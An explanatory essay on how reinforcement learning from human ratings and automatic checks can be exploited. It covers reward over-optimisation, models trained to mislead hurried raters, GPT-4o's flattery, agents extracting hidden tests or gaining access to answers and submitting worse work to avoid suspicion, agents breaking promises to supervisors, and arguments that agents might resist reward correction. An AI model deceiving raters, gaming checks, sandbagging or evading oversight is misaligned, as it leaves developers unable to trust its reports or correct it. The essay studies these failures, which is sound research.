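Rubrics and judges would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved other work. Skill often transfers between checkable subjects. Training on code improved mathematics in *Absolute Zero*, and training on puzzles did so in *ReSyn*. In Wen, Yu and colleagues' experiments, training the 7-billion-parameter model on correct mathematics answers raised its average on two coding tests from 9.7 to 31.5 per cent.

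That last gain probably exaggerates how much the model learned about code. Before training, the model scored lower than a similar one with only 3 billion parameters on the coding tests and on GSM8K, which suggests it had trouble presenting its answers. The same training lowered its instruction-following score from 35.9 to 34.6 per cent and its score on a broad test of knowledge from 47.2 to 43.2 per cent. Both scores rose slightly for the smaller model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

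A program can check the answers to all of these tests. Among DeepSeek-R1's results, AlpacaEval is an exception because a model judges the responses. The round of reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards transferred somewhat to this test, raising the score by about 6 points, but the round that added preference rewards raised it by more than 25. The judge may favour a pleasing style, though, so a higher score does not prove that the advice was sounder.

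### The mix in current training

Published training methods usually combine human and environmental feedback, but at different stages. DeepSeek-R1's training used rules to reward reasoning throughout and added preference rewards only near the end. Surge AI's run used no preferences or demonstrations, but it started from a model that Moonshot had already trained as a coding agent. He et al. likewise relied on Qwen's earlier instruction tuning. In both cases, the environmental stage looks free of human feedback partly because another company had already done the earlier training.

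The largest American companies publish less about their methods, but Kourabi and Patel's account suggests a similar mixture. They report that OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites to train its ChatGPT agent, and that the consumer version of ChatGPT is trained on data from all the company's programs, with further training aimed at its behaviour. OpenAI was also building its own team to produce human data, which would let it avoid paying suppliers' margins.

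## How models exploit human and environmental rewards

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the developer wanted it. A model can earn human rewards with answers that look better than they are, and environmental rewards with actions that satisfy the check without doing the task. Once a model finds such a shortcut, further training may not make it more capable, and can teach it to mislead the people who rely on it. A developer who combines preference rewards with automatic checks has to guard against both problems.

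### Training too long against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimised to score increasingly well on a reward model. Having people check every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", measure of quality. They used the gold model's rankings of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

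The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimisation. It occurred with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

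Here *R* is the gain in gold score, and *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers raises the gold score by 0.83, and picking the best of 148 raises it by 1.00, the maximum. Picking the best of 60,000 raises it by only 0.66. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

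Luck explains some of the shortfall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, the top-scoring answer will often be one whose error happened to raise its score. When quality and error vary equally, only half of any gain in the score reflects better quality. But ordinary random error would slow the improvement, not reverse it, so the language model had probably also learned to produce kinds of answer that the reward model consistently overrates.

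Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner than a smaller one. The KL penalty, which InstructGPT's training also used, worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the language model moved from its starting point, but did not change the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

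Methods that train directly on rankings, such as DPO, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Without one, a developer cannot calculate how many more rankings a longer training run would need.

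### Convincing raters of wrong answers

The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, but real raters make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

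The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One learned from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The last column of the table covers only the cases the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
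|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. With the second reward model, raters choosing between two options were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed all the raters' tests but failed on other inputs.

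Raters had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Experts with plenty of time might not have been persuaded. However, hurried judgements are common in human feedback, and the training did not deliberately encourage deception.

The programming result also shows a risk of environmental feedback. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available for its problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. Although no person scored the programs during training, the model learned to produce code that fooled people.

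### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

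The warning signs before release were weak. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the model.

This failure differs from the one that Gao and colleagues measured. Users did like many of the flattering replies, so predicting their ratings more accurately would not have solved the problem. The ratings recorded whether a reply pleased someone at the time, which is a poor guide to whether it helped them.

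### Passing the tests without doing the task

A set of tests checks only a sample of what a program should do. If a program has to sort any list of numbers and the tests contain three lists, code that stores the three sorted lists will pass. An agent with access to files may also be able to mark a difficult test as skipped, change the test, or read the script that grades its work. The private tests in Gehring and colleagues' *RLEF* guarded against the simplest of these tricks.

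Reinforcement learning can strengthen a shortcut quickly, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it cannot solve, and one of them passes by cheating. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38. The cheating attempt also makes the task look solvable, so a filter that removes problems no model has passed will keep it.

Suppose the model tries a shortcut in 5 per cent of its attempts and the shortcut always works. Cheating then accounts for about 10 per cent of passing attempts if the model's honest attempts succeed half the time, but 51 per cent if they succeed 5 per cent of the time. When developers move a model to harder tasks to keep it learning, they therefore make cheating a larger part of what it learns.

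*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples of capable models cheating in this way. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

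The risk of exploitation depends on how closely the check matches the goal. In chess, winning is both the check and the goal. Lean's check of a proof is almost as good, but it covers only the formal statement Lean receives, which may mistranslate the intended problem. In DeepSeek's training, rewards for matching stored mathematics answers stayed reliable for far longer than preference rewards did. Software tests match the goal less closely than stored answers but more closely than a rater's impression. Developers can fix a loophole once they know about it, but an agent that acts on a computer can also reach the software that checks its work, whereas a chatbot cannot reach its reward model.

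Learning to cheat may also change a model's behaviour elsewhere, which was the main finding of Anthropic's November 2025 study. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more in unrelated situations, because they come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. A loophole in a programming exercise can then lead to safety problems in work unrelated to programming.

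### Models that follow the grader

A model that always skips difficult tests may have learned only that habit. Reward-seeking is more general, because the model predicts what its grader will reward and acts on that prediction. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

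The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here *p*₁ is the rate for the copy that learned that the grader prefers single marks, and *p*₂ is the rate for the copy that learned the opposite. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference. Each term is a logit (the logarithm of the odds), so the measure stays useful when a feature is already very common or very rare.

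They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The model's preferences among those three changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

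A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. An agent has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
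|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader favoured finishing the task changed little, but learning that it favoured honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning stated that leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures, but also that the grader would run unit tests, and the model then broke the promise. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the agent could succeed only by falsifying a report.

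The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for a version trained to hack its rewards. The shift was 2 points for Kimi K2.5 and 15 for its reward-hacking version. The method was less reliable with a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users. That model appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations.

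These results may not apply to every model, or even to the released version of o3, since the checkpoints had no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a short course, and OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning on o3, so both results can be right. Still, the Olmo result is a reason to doubt that training with verifiable rewards always makes a model seek reward.

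### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a model's bad habits by training it on a wider range of tasks, so that a trick that works on one task fails on others. *Physics of RL*, an essay about a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning instead makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

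Training on more environments weakens tricks that work in only one of them, but it doesn't weaken a general habit of inferring what the grader will check. In a run of 10,000 updates on a single environment, a trick specific to that environment could be rewarded every time. If the updates are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each trick has only about 10 chances to be rewarded, while the general habit can still help in all 10,000 updates.

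The toy model in *Physics of RL* also describes how much variety this takes. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, which means that

$$N\approx c\,p^{-k}$$

where *p* is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, *N* is the diversity at which it starts to win, and *c* and *k* are constants. If *k* were 1, reasoning that was ten times rarer would need ten times the diversity. No finite rarity rules it out, so making a model unlikely to think about its grader at the start of training would delay the problem without removing it.

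This argument overlooks that working out what the user wants also helps in every environment. Where the check matches the user's wishes, doing so earns as much reward as studying the grader. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the check is faulty or incomplete, so the size of the effect should depend on how many environments have bad checks. The audit that found serious faults in most of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined suggests that bad checks are not rare.

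### Silver and Sutton's answer and Byrnes's objection

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting independently for months would give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents which reason in non-human ways may be harder to interpret. Their answer to a badly chosen reward is to keep revising it, by letting the user's feedback adjust the network that turns measured signals into a reward. They call this bi-level optimisation, and two nested problems express it:

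$$\max_{\phi}\;U(\pi_\phi),\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

Here *s_t* stands for the signals at time *t*, such as heart rate and hours of sleep, and *r*_φ is the reward that the network computes from them. The agent π_φ learns to maximise that reward. *U* is the user's satisfaction with the agent, and the outer problem adjusts the network's parameters φ to increase *U*. If a fitness agent exhausted its user to raise their daily step count, the user would complain and the network would give steps less weight.

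Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to a well-known thought experiment about an agent that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened, just as people revise the targets they set for one another when somebody games them. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that the time needed for real-world experiments may slow AI systems' self-improvement.

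Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in April 2025 that this leaves the technical alignment problem unsolved. An agent that learns to maximise a user's approval has a reason to get it by any method that works, including deception and manipulation. A sufficiently capable agent would also foresee that a complaint could change its reward, and might conceal the cause of the complaint or prevent the change. Trial and error can correct mistakes that people notice and survive, but Byrnes is concerned about agents that behave well until nobody can correct them.

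Good evidence supports the first part of this objection. GPT-4o's flattery came from giving more weight to users' satisfaction, the signal Silver and Sutton want at the top level. Their defenders could reply that a thumbs-up doesn't measure consequences because it comes before the user has acted on the advice. But users often have to judge an agent before the consequences are known, and Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, even when they could run the programs.

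Silver and Sutton can cite successful corrections. In the 2017 Atari experiments, new comparisons collected during training stopped agents from exploiting an outdated reward model. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it acted on public complaints and its own judgement, because the ratings had been favourable. An automatic loop that relied only on those ratings would have continued to reward flattery.

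These experiments give less support to the claim that agents will resist correction. The late o3 checkpoint became mostly honest, rather than persisting in finishing tasks, once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who controls the reward can easily redirect such a model, which suits Silver and Sutton's plan. But its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. It gave much less weight to what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and its behaviour would be hard to predict if it concluded that nobody was grading it.

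None of these experiments trained an agent with the nested design, so they test it only indirectly. The design looks workable for a fitness assistant, whose mistakes are mostly visible and reversible. For agents that can influence the people who rate them, or gain control of the systems that compute their rewards, Byrnes has the stronger case, because nothing in the proposal makes honest success more rewarding than successful manipulation.

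### Better checks, mixed rewards and human review

More thorough tests remove particular shortcuts. The programming problems in Wen and colleagues' study had an average of 34 tests each, and requiring a program to pass them all to earn the reward would have penalised much of the faulty code that passed the two simplest. Surge AI's reward closed another common loophole by falling to zero if an agent broke anything that had worked before. But thorough tests are not enough when an agent tries to extract hidden tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a developer also has to keep the checker out of the agent's reach.

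When some loopholes remain, developers can limit the damage by changing the instructions. With "inoculation prompting", they tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting, so cheating no longer conflicts with its instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour, but they cite a 2026 study in which the method still led to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

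Mixed rewards have worked better when each part covers a specific weakness of the other. In the bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues, tests kept the programs correct while a comparison with human work kept the changes small. In GPT-4o's training, by contrast, adding a reward weakened a useful existing one.

OpenAI has also tried rewarding good character directly. In 2026, it reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved results on several alignment benchmarks. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 updates and about 51,000 attempts. The model improved in subjects outside its training and better resisted prompts to adopt a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and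 Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

A reward for honesty still comes from a grader, so a reward-seeking model could score well on it without becoming honest elsewhere. Some of the same Apollo and OpenAI researchers found some support for this worry in an earlier study in 2025. Their alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

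Human review is error-prone. Wen and colleagues found that raters who had ten minutes and could run a program were wrong 45.7 per cent of the time after the model was trained. Tools that reveal what happens inside a model could help reviewers do better. In the 2024 study, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) detected flaws that researchers had planted in a model with near-perfect accuracy, but it did no better than chance at detecting misleading answers that arose from ordinary training.

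Anthropic has since had more success with a related problem, detecting when a model is aware of a grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of this awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of its score had depended on attention to the grader.
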